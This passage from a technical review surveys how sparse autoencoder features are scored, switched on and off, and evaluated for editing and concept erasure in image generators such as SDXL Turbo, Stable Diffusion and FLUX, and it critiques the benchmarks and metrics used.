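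Narrow features tend to score higher. A feature that fires only on white horses will usually score higher than one that fires on all horses, so splitting a concept can raise the score. Pach and colleagues studied SAEs on layer 11 of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When they enlarged the dictionary from 1 to 64 times the length of the activation, the best feature's score rose from 0.61 to 1.00. A score of 1.00 requires images with almost identical vectors. A perfectly selective feature for "red" could score badly, because red dresses, cars and berries have little else in common. The score therefore suits kinds of object better than attributes, although many edits concern attributes.

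MonoSemanticity scores also depend on the separate network used to compute them, so scores from different networks are not comparable. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the mean cosine similarity between the vectors of two images was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP. When they scored the same SAEs with each network, the MonoSemanticity scores were also lowest with DINOv3 and highest with CLIP.

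Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, does without the separate network and compares images by the SAE features they activate. A feature counts as active on an image if it exceeds its own average on the training data. If $B_n$ is the set of active features on image $n$, the similarity of two images is

$$J(B_n, B_m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|},$$

the number of features they share divided by the number active on either. Two images with four active features each, three of them shared, have a similarity of 3/5. A feature's score is the average similarity of pairs of images on which it is active, and Filus and Pokuciński estimate it from up to 1,000 random pairs. They reason that a feature for bird wings will often fire together with features for beaks and feathers, whereas a feature that mixes several concepts will keep changing company.

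On SAEs trained on DINOv3, the two scores ranked features similarly, with a correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs, but they disagreed on some features. One feature's top images mixed islands with musical instruments, and another's mixed animals, textures, boats and food. The Tversky score was low for both, at 0.12 and 0.05 respectively. The MonoSemanticity score was about 0.3 for both, and was higher for the second feature than the first.

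The new score measures how consistent the surroundings of a concept are, so a "red" feature would score badly on it too. It also depends on the SAE's sparsity. Two images that share only the feature in question have a similarity of 1/19 if each has 10 active features, but 1/127 if each has 64. Filus and Pokuciński also tested how well the scores predict the effect of deleting features. They trained a classifier on the SAE's features, removed those with the most weight for one class, and measured the drop in accuracy on that class. For CLIP, an SAE's average Tversky score was more closely related to the drop than its MonoSemanticity score. But removing inputs from a classifier is far easier than removing an object from a picture, and neither score uses the decoder direction.

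### Changing a feature and measuring two things

To test effect locality, a researcher generates a picture twice with the same prompt, starting noise and settings, and changes the feature in only one run. Any difference between the pictures must then come from that change. If the starting noise also differed, the target object and the background would both change for reasons unrelated to the feature.

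Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 cases from 100 target concepts, each in ten contexts. The targets are changes to an object's appearance or shape, such as its colour, material, or pattern. Some prompts leave the attribute unspecified, and others specify a conflicting one, for example a blue dress when the edit should make it red. A segmentation model outlines the object in the unedited picture, and all comparisons use that outline.

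The change in the target is measured with SigLIP 2, a network that places images and text in a shared space where a picture is close to its description. The target gain is the increase in similarity between the outlined region and the request, such as "red dress". SigLIP 2 is also used to choose the feature, so a mistake it makes about "red" could affect both the choice and the score.

Xu and colleagues measure side effects with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). LPIPS passes the original and edited images through a pretrained recognition network and adds up the weighted differences between the activations they produce. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a more noticeable difference. LPIPS is less sensitive to tiny shifts than a pixel-by-pixel comparison, and more sensitive to changes in texture or shape. They compute it only outside the target region, so the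 intended change to the dress does not raise the score.

Edits with similar target gains can differ in how much they change the rest of the image, and a benchmark that measured only target gain would miss this difference. On SANA-Sprint, a one-step diffusion transformer, changing the prompt to describe the edited scene gave a target gain of 0.038, and steering with a dense direction gave 0.039. LPIPS outside the target region was 0.393 with the new prompt and 0.147 with the dense direction.

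LPIPS outside the region is meaningful only alongside the target gain, because an edit that does nothing gets a perfect 0. It also excludes unwanted changes inside the outline, such as a change to the cut of a dress that was only meant to turn red. If the dress becomes wider or casts a red reflection on the floor, the change outside the outline counts as damage, although a user might regard it as part of a good edit.

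### Measuring erasure with UnlearnCanvas

Studies of concept erasure usually rely on classifiers. Most of the SAE studies use *UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark created by Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024). They collected 20 photographs for each of 20 kinds of object and used a commercial service to redraw every photograph in 60 artistic styles. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on these pictures and trained one classifier to recognise the objects and another to recognise the styles. The stylised pictures are uniform enough for the style classifier to reach 98 percent accuracy on the fine-tuned generator's output. In a similar test with WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, accuracy was 56.7 percent. Cywiński and Deja, like later SAE studies, use 50 of the 60 styles.

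After erasing a concept, the researcher generates pictures from prompts such as "An image of a horse in Van Gogh style" and computes three accuracies. If the erased concept is "horse", unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures from horse prompts that the object classifier does not label "horse". In-domain retain accuracy is the share of pictures from prompts for other objects that the same classifier labels correctly. Cross-domain retain accuracy is the share of pictures that the style classifier labels with the requested style. When the erased concept is a style, the two classifiers swap roles.

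Unlearning accuracy measures the change in the target. The other two metrics measure side effects, but only roughly, because they compare a picture with a label, not with the picture the generator would have made without the edit. If an edit that erases a horse also replaces the surrounding meadow with a beach, this does not lower either score as long as the style stays the same.

In-domain accuracy also depends heavily on when a feature fires. If SAeUron's horse feature doesn't fire on dogs, pictures of dogs barely change, regardless of what its decoder direction would do to them, as long as the program keeps the reconstruction error. High in-domain accuracy is therefore better evidence of selectivity than of effect locality.

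A more serious problem is that unlearning accuracy can be high even when an edit ruins the image. When the edit is meant to erase horses, the object classifier must choose one of 20 labels, and every label except "horse" counts as a success. An edit that turned every requested horse into a flat grey rectangle would score 95 percent if the classifier spread its guesses evenly over the labels, and 100 percent if it labelled every rectangle "dog". In-domain accuracy can't detect this damage, because it uses prompts for other objects. Cross-domain accuracy would fall only if the sample included the ruined images and their style had become unrecognisable.

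### Detecting ruined pictures

Many papers add the Fréchet inception distance (FID) as a measure of image quality. It compares two collections of pictures, such as edited and reference images. A recognition network turns each picture into a vector, and for each collection the researcher computes the mean vector $m$ and the covariance matrix $C$, which describes how the vectors vary around the mean. The distance is

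$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values mean that the collections resemble each other more. FID never compares an edited picture with its unedited version, so it can't identify which pictures are bad, and a small number of ruined ones may hardly affect it.

FID depends on which pictures go into the collections. In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues computed it on pictures of objects other than the erased one, which is useful for measuring damage to other concepts but does not test the erasure itself. In Cywiński and Deja's comparison, SAeUron had the fourth-lowest FID of ten methods, although Cassano and colleagues later found artefacts in 57 percent of its object erasures.

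The artefact rate is the share of edited pictures that a judge marks as visibly corrupted. The judge was Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba that answers questions about images. Its instructions listed three defects: a large blob that doesn't match the surrounding style, a picture that is mostly one colour, and a faint silhouette on a flat background. They allowed abstract or noisy pictures if the style was consistent. On 1,020 pictures without any erasure, the judge marked 2 percent as corrupted for Stable Diffusion and 1 percent for SDXL Turbo.

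Cassano and colleagues then asked 18 people to judge 150 pictures, and their answers agreed well. The majority marked 90.7 percent of the pictures edited with SAEmnesia as corrupted, but the model marked only 39.5 percent. Among unedited pictures, the people marked none and the model marked 10 percent. The model put the groups in the right order but greatly understated the gap between them. Its list of defects also describes the damage that SAE rescaling tends to leave, so the model could miss other kinds of failure, such as a repeated texture or an animal with a fifth leg.

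Unlearning accuracy can miss artefacts, and the artefact rate can miss failed erasures, since an untouched picture of a horse passes easily. Cassano and colleagues combine the measures by averaging the three accuracies with 100 minus the artefact rate. This average can be high even when few pictures are erased cleanly. For SAeUron, roughly 87 percent of pictures count as erased and 57 percent have artefacts. If both rates describe the same pictures, between 30 and 43 percent are both erased and free of artefacts, yet the combined average is 72.47. Counting the pictures that pass both tests would measure clean erasure directly.

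### Interpreting a feature through reconstruction

Interventions can also help to establish what a feature represents. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) studied features that fire on nearly the same images and patches but represent different properties, such as whether a bird has a pattern and how dense the pattern is. Heat maps can't distinguish these features. The study used SAEs on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which analyse images but don't generate them, so the researchers added a separate decoder to turn the networks' patch vectors back into a picture.

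Each edit covered the smallest group of patches that contained at least 80 percent of the feature's activation. The feature was rescaled on those patches, with the SAE's reconstruction error kept, and one picture was decoded with the feature weakened and another with it strengthened. The images that activated one feature most strongly all showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have stood for the pose of the tail, its prominence, or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white and did not change its pose.

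To test whether such pictures improve explanations in general, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, some evidence about a feature and two new images that were similar overall but activated the feature very differently. The model had to pick the image with the higher activation. The test covered 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs for each of eight combinations of dataset and network. Random guessing would be right half the time.

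On a dataset of North American birds with DINOv3, 66.3 percent of answers were correct when only the strongest examples were shown. Adding images on which the feature was weak raised this to 73.0 percent, and adding reconstructions raised it further to 74.8 percent. Across the eight combinations, the weak examples added between 1.7 and 6.9 percentage points. The reconstructions then added between 0.4 and 1.8 points in seven combinations and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in the eighth. Reconstructions thus add information that activation patterns lack, but showing where a feature does not fire helps more and takes less computation. The game measures how well the evidence predicts firing, so it can't show whether the explanation would predict the result of an edit.

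In another test, which comes closer to that question, the researchers fed the edited pictures back into the network and checked whether the feature had moved in the intended direction. It had done so in only 64.4 percent of the edits to single patch features. In the rest, the picture did not reflect the researchers' change to the vectors. Some of these failures may come from the added decoder, which an image generator would not need.

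### Controls

Almost any sufficiently large change to the activations alters a picture, so a feature's effect has to exceed that of a random feature that is active on the same image and pushed by the same amount. Gu and colleagues' results show why the pushes should be the same size. They used gradients to rank patch features by their estimated influence on a feature of the whole image. Changing the top-ranked features moved the whole-image feature by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active ones, a ratio of 33. But the changes to the random features were less than a quarter as large. Relative to the size of the change, the ratio was about ten.

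Random features also need the same search for a steering strength. Xu and colleagues try several strengths in each case and report the one with the highest target gain. Since the score varies somewhat by chance, even a useless feature would probably show a small gain at its best strength. It also helps to encode and decode the activations without changing any feature, which isolates the damage from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

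Comparing the SAE feature with a dense direction tests whether the SAE is needed. Xu and colleagues compute this direction by generating the picture once from the original prompt and once from a prompt for the edited scene, then subtracting the activations. They apply it within the same outline as the SAE feature. The dense direction has an unfair advantage as a practical method because it requires the target picture in advance, but it is a demanding reference for what one direction can achieve.

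Edits also have to be compared at equal target change, because a weak edit usually does little damage. On Nitro-1-PixArt, another one-step diffusion transformer, one of Xu and colleagues' SAEs produced an LPIPS of 0.054 outside the target region, compared with 0.060 for the dense direction. The SAE's target gain was also smaller, at 0.023 compared with 0.029, so the dense direction might have done as little damage at a lower strength. Extra strength can also add damage without any benefit. In one of Xu and colleagues' red-dress examples, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled LPIPS outside the dress and did not increase the target gain.

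The matching can matter a lot, as Gu and colleagues' results show. They steered whole-image features along either a gradient, which serves as their dense direction, or a combination of up to 256 SAE decoder directions. With pushes of equal size, the gradient changed the picture more than 100 times as much, measured by the mean squared difference between pixels, but it also moved the target feature more than twice as far. When the push along the decoder directions was tripled, the target moved slightly further than it had with the gradient, and the gradient's change to the picture was then about 14 times as large.

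## Switching features on and off in SDXL Turbo and Stable Diffusion

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, describe their SAEs as the first for the internal activations of a text-to-image generator. They chose SDXL Turbo in its one-step mode so they could study where in the network a feature acts without tracking when it acts. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi then studied timing in Stable Diffusion, which takes many steps.

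### Features in four blocks of SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo's U-Net has 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues switched them off one at a time and kept the four that changed the pictures most: down.2.1 in the first half of the network, mid.0 at its narrowest point, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the second half. They trained a separate SAE for each block on the block's update, which is its output minus its input:

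$$\Delta = D^{\mathrm{out}} - D^{\mathrm{in}} .$$

A block's update contains only what that block adds, whereas its output also includes what earlier blocks added. The 1.5 million prompts, each with a 16 by 16 grid of positions, provided 384 million updates per block for training. Each update has 1,280 numbers, and each SAE has 5,120 features. The first SAEs kept 10 features active per position, and the best kept 160.

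Switching off down.2.1 changed the whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects. Up.0.1 seemed to supply most of the colours and textures, and up.0.0 added local details. Surkov and colleagues found the effect of mid.0 hard to describe.

Individual features mostly fit these roles. In one test, the researchers generated an image of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, then strengthened and weakened the most active features of each block. In down.2.1, weakening one feature removed chains of lights from the background, and weakening another changed the type of suit. In up.0.1, features controlled light, shadow and the colour of the fur. In up.0.0, six of the nine features they examined had the expected effect, including one for the buttons on the suit. The features in mid.0 had clear heat maps on necks, chests or parts of faces, but changing them barely altered the picture.

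They made these changes by adding or subtracting decoder directions, not by substituting the SAE's reconstruction. With 10 features active, replacing down.2.1's update with its reconstruction had altered the image by an average LPIPS of 0.26, even though no feature had been changed.

### Testing what the features fire on and what they do

To measure selectivity, Surkov and colleagues took ten random images from the top 5 percent that activated a feature and computed the average CLIP similarity between them. The average over features was 0.70 to 0.76, depending on the block, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for individual neurons. It was 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images from the same prompt. The advantage over neurons was smallest in mid.0, where features averaged 0.70 and neurons 0.67.

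They tested causal effects by generating pictures from an empty prompt. At the chosen block they discarded the usual update and added a single decoder direction in its place:

$$D^{\mathrm{out}\prime} = D^{\mathrm{in}} + \gamma\, k\, \mu_i\, d_i ,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation when it fires and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The factor $k$, the number of features normally active at a position, makes up for the missing ones. Features from down.2.1 often produced recognisable objects this way, and features from up.0.1 produced texture-like images.

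For down.2.1, they also compared these pictures with written descriptions of the features. GPT-4o captioned each feature from images on which it fired strongly, weakly or not at all. The captions had a CLIP similarity of 0.21 to the strongest examples, 0.12 to random images and 0.19 to the empty-prompt pictures, which GPT-4o had not seen. Even pictures generated directly from the captions reached only 0.25. On average, then, the images that activate a down.2.1 feature agree well with what the feature produces when switched on. The test can't measure side effects, however, because an empty prompt specifies nothing to preserve. It also covers only one block, since the captions for the other three were unsatisfactory.

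The captions were less reliable guides to when a feature fires. For each feature, Surkov and colleagues generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to its caption. The feature fired somewhere in 60 percent of these pictures, compared with 6 percent of pictures from random prompts. Some misses may be due to poor captions or to pictures that didn't follow their prompts.

Another experiment measured how far edits spread beyond the area where a feature is active. The researchers scaled each edit in proportion to the feature's activation, so any change where the feature was inactive must have come from later layers. They measured the average colour change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 765. At a strength of −5, features in down.2.1 changed the active area by 124 and the inactive area by 94, while features in up.0.1 changed them by 73 and 16. (The paper labels the larger figure in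 each pair as the change outside the active area, but that would contradict its own conclusion, so the labels are presumably swapped.) Edits in up.0.1 therefore stayed much closer to the active area, probably because fewer layers remained to spread them.

A feature's heat map is a poor guide to how far its effect will spread, because the features with the most local effects do not have the most compact heat maps. EPFL's project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, describes the activations in down.2.1 and up.0.1 as scattered and those in mid.0 and up.0.0 as more concentrated.

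### From one step to many

*One-Step is Enough* takes its title from the finding that SAEs trained on images generated in one step also work on longer runs. Surkov and colleagues applied them without further training to SDXL Turbo with four steps and to the base SDXL model with 20 steps. The SAEs explained a high share of the variance throughout, and the features active at each step closely resembled those at the previous step. But small changes between neighbouring steps can add up to a large difference between the first step and the last. The results also don't show that a feature has the same effect at whichever step it is switched on.

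Example edits on base SDXL suggest that a feature's effect depends on when it is switched on. The researchers switched features on at step 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 of a 25-step run and left them on until the end. Starting at step 0 changed the picture heavily, and later starts preserved more of it. Features in up.0.1 began to have an effect later than features in down.2.1.

Base SDXL uses guidance, so Surkov and colleagues had to change their method. Adding the same direction in both the prompted and the unprompted run cancels much of its effect. When they did this with a tiger-texture feature, no tiger texture appeared, even at twice the strength that worked when they added it only in the prompted run. Adding the direction in the prompted run and subtracting it in the unprompted run worked best.

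The researchers also trained an SAE on one-step pictures from FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of the diffusion transformer FLUX.1. The SAE's features worked in four-step runs and in 25-step runs of FLUX.1 Dev, a related model. The evidence consists of selected examples. For these edits, the researchers added each direction after every layer from layer 18 onwards, rather than only at the layer where the SAE was trained.

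### RIEBench

To compare SAE features with other ways of editing, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark that transfers features from one picture's generation to another's. The prompts come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and "a cute little pig with big eyes". The bunny picture is the original, or target, and the pig picture is the source of the features. Both pictures start from the same noise, so they usually have a similar layout.

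The segmentation model Grounded SAM2 outlines the pig in one picture and the bunny in the other. The researchers then rank the features with Cywiński and Deja's importance score, comparing the pig with the bunny only inside the outlines and averaging over the denoising steps. They combine the rankings from all four blocks, so a single edit can use features from several blocks. They then generate the bunny picture again while adding the highest-ranked features and subtracting the lowest-ranked ones, in amounts that vary from step to step.

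The masks depend on the type of edit. To add an object, such as flowers in a woman's hair, the researchers take both sets of activations from the area where the flowers appear in the source picture. To delete an object, they compare it with the rest of the original picture, then subtract its features and add background features. To change the style, they use the whole image. The method requires a finished picture of the desired result, but Xu and colleagues later removed this requirement.

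The prompts come from PIEBench, an image-editing benchmark. Surkov and colleagues took the first 50 examples from each of nine edit types and kept those in which both pictures showed what they should and the masks were accurate. This left 296 pairs, so the results describe edits on pictures for which generation and segmentation had already worked well.

Each edited picture is scored on its CLIP similarity to the edit prompt, which should rise, and its LPIPS distance from the original, which should stay low. LPIPS covers the entire picture, including the object that is supposed to change, so turning a bunny completely into a pig raises LPIPS more than a partial change does, even if the background stays identical. A fair comparison between methods therefore holds LPIPS equal.

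One baseline transfers individual neurons in place of SAE features. The other is a dense direction, which the paper calls steering. It adds the block's whole update from the source mask and subtracts the update from the target mask. Surkov and colleagues publish the scores as curves for different strengths and numbers of features. They compare as follows:

| Edit type | Pairs | Result at equal LPIPS | Block supplying most features |
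|---|---:|---|---|
| Change object | 36 | Neurons best for large changes; otherwise similar | up.0.0 |
| Add object | 27 | All similar | up.0.0 |
| Delete object | 43 | All similar | up.0.0 |
| Change content, such as a facial expression | 21 | SAE and dense direction better than neurons | up.0.0 |
| Change pose | 20 | No method works well | up.0.0 |
| Change colour | 30 | SAE and dense direction better than neurons | up.0.1 |
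| Change material | 26 | SAE and dense direction better than neurons | up.0.1 |
| Change background | 46 | All similar | up.0.1 |
| Change style | 47 | SAE and dense direction better than neurons | up.0.1 |

SAE features did not clearly beat the dense direction in any category. Their advantage is that they need fewer units, each of which a person can inspect. The edits used 40 to 640 SAE features, compared with 12,800 to 204,800 neurons, or 320 times as many. But 640 is the number of features active at one position across all four blocks, so the largest SAE edits transfer much of what the SAE has captured. As the number of features grows, the edit approaches the dense direction, except for what the SAE fails to reconstruct. RIEBench therefore mainly tests groups of features and provides little evidence about how precisely a single feature can edit.

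The researchers report that deleted objects often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. In one example, they tried to remove a laptop from a table where a lion was sitting, and the laptop appeared in another place. The edit acts directly only inside the mask and the prompt still includes a laptop, so the model can presumably still draw one elsewhere. CLIP similarity may not detect this failure, because a picture with the laptop in a new place can still resemble "a lion in a suit sitting at a table". Cassano and colleagues later found that using SDXL Turbo features for erasure also left artefacts.

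Pose edits failed for a different reason. Turning a lying dog into a jumping one requires moving the legs, body and head, but the intervention essentially adds fixed vectors to a masked area. Even a perfectly selective feature for "jumping" might not help if the edit is confined to the outline of the lying dog.

The last column of the table supports the division of labour between up.0.0 and up.0.1. Surkov and colleagues were surprised that so few features came from down.2.1, because that block had strong effects when they edited pictures by hand. The design of the benchmark may explain why a block with strong effects supplied so few features. The two runs share their noise and most of their prompt, so features that control the overall composition may fire similarly in both and get low scores. The ranking also favours blocks that concentrate a difference in a few features over blocks that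 spread it across many.

### Stable Diffusion at three moments

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 steps. They collected block updates at the first, middle and last steps, and trained separate SAEs for each of these steps, for each of three blocks, and for the runs with and without the prompt. Each SAE has 5,120 features.

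They named features using automatic segmentation. For each of 40,000 prompts, they generated a picture, outlined its objects and compared each outline with the areas where features had fired. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If the IoU exceeded 0.5, they added the object's name to the feature's list of labels.

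They used these labels to predict where an object would appear before the picture was finished. At each position, they measured how close the labels of the most active features were in meaning to a noun in the prompt, such as "palm". The positions with the closest match formed the predicted outline. On 5,000 new prompts, activations from the middle block at the first step gave an average IoU of about 0.26. Two regions of equal size have this IoU when they share about 41 percent of their area.

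The U-Net had not yet completed its first pass at that point, and its first estimate of the finished picture would show nothing recognisable. But the starting noise and the prompt largely determine the picture with this kind of sampler, so some form of layout information must already be present. The experiment shows that SAE features make part of that information readable. The score of 0.26 is modest, because labelling the whole picture "sky" would match it if sky covered 26 percent of the picture. Predictions improved until about the middle of the run and then levelled off.

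The researchers then tried to control the layout. They chose an object and a quadrant of the picture, added the object's decoder directions inside the quadrant and subtracted them elsewhere:

$$\Delta'_{p} = \begin{cases} \Delta_{p} + \beta_p \sum_{i \in C} d_i & \text{inside the quadrant,}\\ \Delta_{p} - \sum_{i \in C} d_i & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is the set of features labelled with the object, and $\beta_p$ is proportional to the total strength of the features at position $p$. Tinaz and colleagues describe this as setting the features to a chosen value inside the quadrant and to zero outside it. The formula differs slightly, because outside the quadrant it subtracts the same amount regardless of how strongly a feature fires.

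The edit was applied at the middle block during the first 40 percent of denoising, the next 40 percent or the final 20 percent. The test covered ten objects, including a dog, a banana and a car, in all four quadrants. A segmentation model located the object in the finished picture, and the edit counted as a success if the object's centre lay in the chosen quadrant. Random placement would succeed 25 percent of the time.

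To edit style, the researchers added one direction at every position. They used 1,000 prompts to test features for a cartoon look, for sea and sand, and for paintings. They counted an edit as a success if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the feature's labels.

| Stage of the edit | Object in chosen quadrant | Successful style edits | Rise in CLIP similarity (style) | LPIPS from original (style) |
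|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Edits made early in the run could place objects but not control style. Adding the cartoon direction at that stage changed the composition but did not make the image a cartoon. In the middle of the run, the same kind of edit changed the style and left objects roughly where they were. Trying to move an object at this stage mostly distorted the picture. In one case, a teacup in the chosen quadrant turned into a book, while the large book that was supposed to move stayed in place. Edits at the end of the run changed only small textures.

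Predicted outlines were least accurate at the first step, when placement worked best, and most accurate late in the run, when placement did no better than chance. At the last step, a feature's heat map could therefore show exactly where a dog is even if the feature is useless for moving it.

Differences in set-up may explain part of the pattern. The placement strength was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the final stage. These numbers are not directly comparable, because each stage used a different SAE, but the paper doesn't test whether a stronger middle-stage edit would have placed more objects. A stronger edit might instead have ruined more pictures, since the middle-stage edits already caused distortions. The final stage also covered half as many steps as each of the others.

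The style results also need caution because any increase in similarity, however small, counts as a success. An edit unrelated to the style might achieve that about half the time, so the early rate of 69 percent is weak evidence of control. Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features at the middle step and looked for matches in the other SAEs by comparing labels. Some early edits may have failed because the early SAE had no close match. Labels on the same feature were also less alike at the first step, where their average similarity to their centre was 0.588, than at the last, where it was 0.664.

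### Choosing a feature, a block and a moment

These two studies use separate SAEs, which makes it hard to follow one concept through the network, because feature 500 in one SAE need not correspond to feature 500 in another. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single SAE for all 50 steps of SDXL 1.0 and the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues chose. This SAE adjusts for differences between blocks and steps but uses the same decoder directions throughout.

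With this SAE, the five features that best represented a concept in down.2.1 changed during a run. Their average overlap with the set from the first step fell from 0.746 early on to 0.485 at the end. The share of a concept's activity in down.2.1 also tended to fall, while the shares in mid.0 and up.0.1 grew. For trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, prominent features in down.2.1 faded as others in up.0.1 became active. This helps to reconcile the two earlier studies, because an SAE trained on one step can still describe later activations well even though the features that matter for a particular concept change.

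Lei and Yao measured how features fire, so their results don't show that the best place to edit a concept moves in the same way. The interventions in the other two studies are more direct evidence, but they don't give a rule that holds for every generator. Surkov and colleagues found that features in the middle block of SDXL Turbo had weak effects. Tinaz and colleagues could place objects by editing the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only with strong edits, perhaps because the U-Net's shortcuts and the run without the prompt carried information past the edit.

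The right feature therefore depends on the edit as well as the concept. Suppose a user wants to turn a cat into a tiger. If only the coat should change, a natural choice is to apply the tiger-texture feature in up.0.1 to the cat's body once the layout has formed. If the tiger should sit in another corner, the edit has to begin earlier and probably needs a feature that affects composition. Both features may fail to give the animal a new pose. Even if the texture feature changes the coat very precisely, that does not predict how well any feature could move the animal.

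## Editing through features of the text embedding

With an SAE on the text encoder, researchers do not have to choose a block in the image network. The encoder runs once per prompt, before denoising starts, and an SAE trained on its output has features that fire on tokens (words or parts of words). Selectivity and centralisation mean the same as before, but spatial localisation has no direct equivalent because a token's position in the prompt does not specify a position in the image. Edits change the text embedding that the image network receives and leave the network unchanged.

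### Adding a whole concept prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, control a concept by means of a second prompt. To suppress nudity, they write a list of nine words and phrases for it, run the list through the text encoder, and pass the result through the SAE. They then add the decoded result to the user's prompt:

$$x' = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\big(\lambda\, z(x_C)\big).$$

Here $x$ holds the token vectors of the user's prompt, $x_C$ those of the concept prompt, and $z(x_C)$ the features that activate on the concept prompt. To remove a concept, the method uses a negative steering strength $\lambda$.

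Nobody selects a feature in this method. Every feature that fires on the concept prompt enters the sum, up to 32 per token in the SAE for unsafe content. Since the decoder computes $\hat{x}_C = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z(x_C) + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$, the edit is equal to

$$x' = x + \lambda\,(\hat{x}_C - b_{\mathrm{pre}}).$$

If the SAE reconstructs well, this is almost the same as adding the concept prompt's own vectors minus a constant, which needs no SAE. None of the rival methods in the paper does that, so we can't tell from the results whether the sparse features contribute anything. The size of the dictionary hardly mattered. The share of pictures with nudity stayed between 0.36 and 0.53 percent with dictionaries of 3,072 to 49,152 features, as expected if the method depends on the sum and not on how the SAE divides it into features.

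The main test used I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that contain no explicit words but often lead Stable Diffusion to produce unsafe pictures. At $\lambda = -0.5$, a nudity detector flagged 0.36 percent of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 17.8 percent without steering. TraSCE, the best earlier method, scored 0.45 percent, a difference of about four pictures if both methods produced one picture per prompt. Kim and Ghadiyaram had trained the SAE on these prompts and also compared steering strengths on them, so the result may overstate how well the method works on new prompts. On four sets of adversarial prompts that they had not used for training, the average attack success rate was 4.28 percent, compared with 87.05 percent for the unprotected generator. They call this the best average, but MACE, a method that retrains part of the generator, averages 1.68 percent in their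 table.

Side effects on ordinary prompts were small but measurable. On captions of everyday photographs, FID rose from 16.71 to 18.67, and the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 31.3 to 30.8. In a study with 50 harmless pictures, 22 participants preferred the steered version 44.7 percent of the time and the original 44.9 percent. They judged only visual quality, so a steered picture could do well even if it showed a different scene.

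The evidence for edits to styles and attributes consists of examples. The concept prompt "minimalist" made a landscape plainer, "winter" removed the leaves from a tree, and "A blue car" turned a car blue. Concept Sliders, an earlier method, requires a separately trained adapter for each such attribute, whereas one SAE was enough for all the examples on SDXL Turbo. But the formula adds the vectors by position, so the third vector of the concept prompt changes the third vector of the user's prompt, whatever word is there. A user with two cars in the prompt therefore can't choose which one turns blue.

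### Steering with single text features

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) steered Stable Diffusion with one text feature at a time. They kept only features that fired on nouns, adjectives or adverbs, about 10 percent of the dictionary. To name a feature, they generated four pictures with and without it and asked a vision-language model what had changed. The labels, such as "elderly", "sunglasses" and "anime", therefore describe a feature's effect on the picture rather than the words it fires on.

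They then checked 100 pairs of prompts and attributes with CLIP. The steered pictures had a similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the prompt with the attribute added, so the attribute was apparently visible. But the unsteered pictures had a similarity of 0.264 to the original prompt. Steering reduced that similarity by 0.048, four times the 0.012 difference between the steered pictures' two scores. Some loss is expected when a picture gains something the prompt doesn't mention. The comparison also doesn't include the unsteered pictures' similarity to the extended prompt as a control, so part of the 0.012 could come from the longer caption.

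### Changing one word

*SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) applies the edit to a single token. In a picture of a woman and a child, a user can make the woman laugh by changing only the vector for "woman". The paper's SAE was trained on the output of T5, a text encoder that FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 both use. The SAE has 65,536 features, of which about 300 are active per token.

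To find a direction for laughter, they compare a source prompt such as "a woman" with a target prompt such as "a woman laughing". For each prompt they record the highest activation that each feature reaches on any token, since they don't know in advance which token carries the information. They then compute the ratio

$$R_i = \frac{z_i^{\mathrm{target}}}{z_i^{\mathrm{source}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and divide all the ratios by the largest. Features above a threshold keep their activation from the target prompt, and all others become zero.

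The ratio strongly favours features that were inactive on the source prompt. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, a feature whose activation rises from 0 to 2 has a ratio of 2,000, one that rises from 0 to 0.8 has a ratio of 800, and one that rises from 0.5 to 3 has a ratio of only about 6. With a threshold of 0.3, the method keeps the first two and discards the third, even though its activation rose most. The ratio therefore suits attributes that are absent from the source prompt better than concepts whose features were already weakly active.

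One pair of prompts gives a weak and noisy direction, so Kamenetsky and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 pairs for each edit, such as "man eating cake" and "happy man eating cake". They stacked the 100 lists and used singular value decomposition to find the direction that best fits all of them. A feature that fires for only one pair, for example because of the cake, gets little weight. This direction, $u$, still combines features, so the method doesn't assume that one feature holds the whole concept.

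The edit then replaces the chosen token's vector $p$ with

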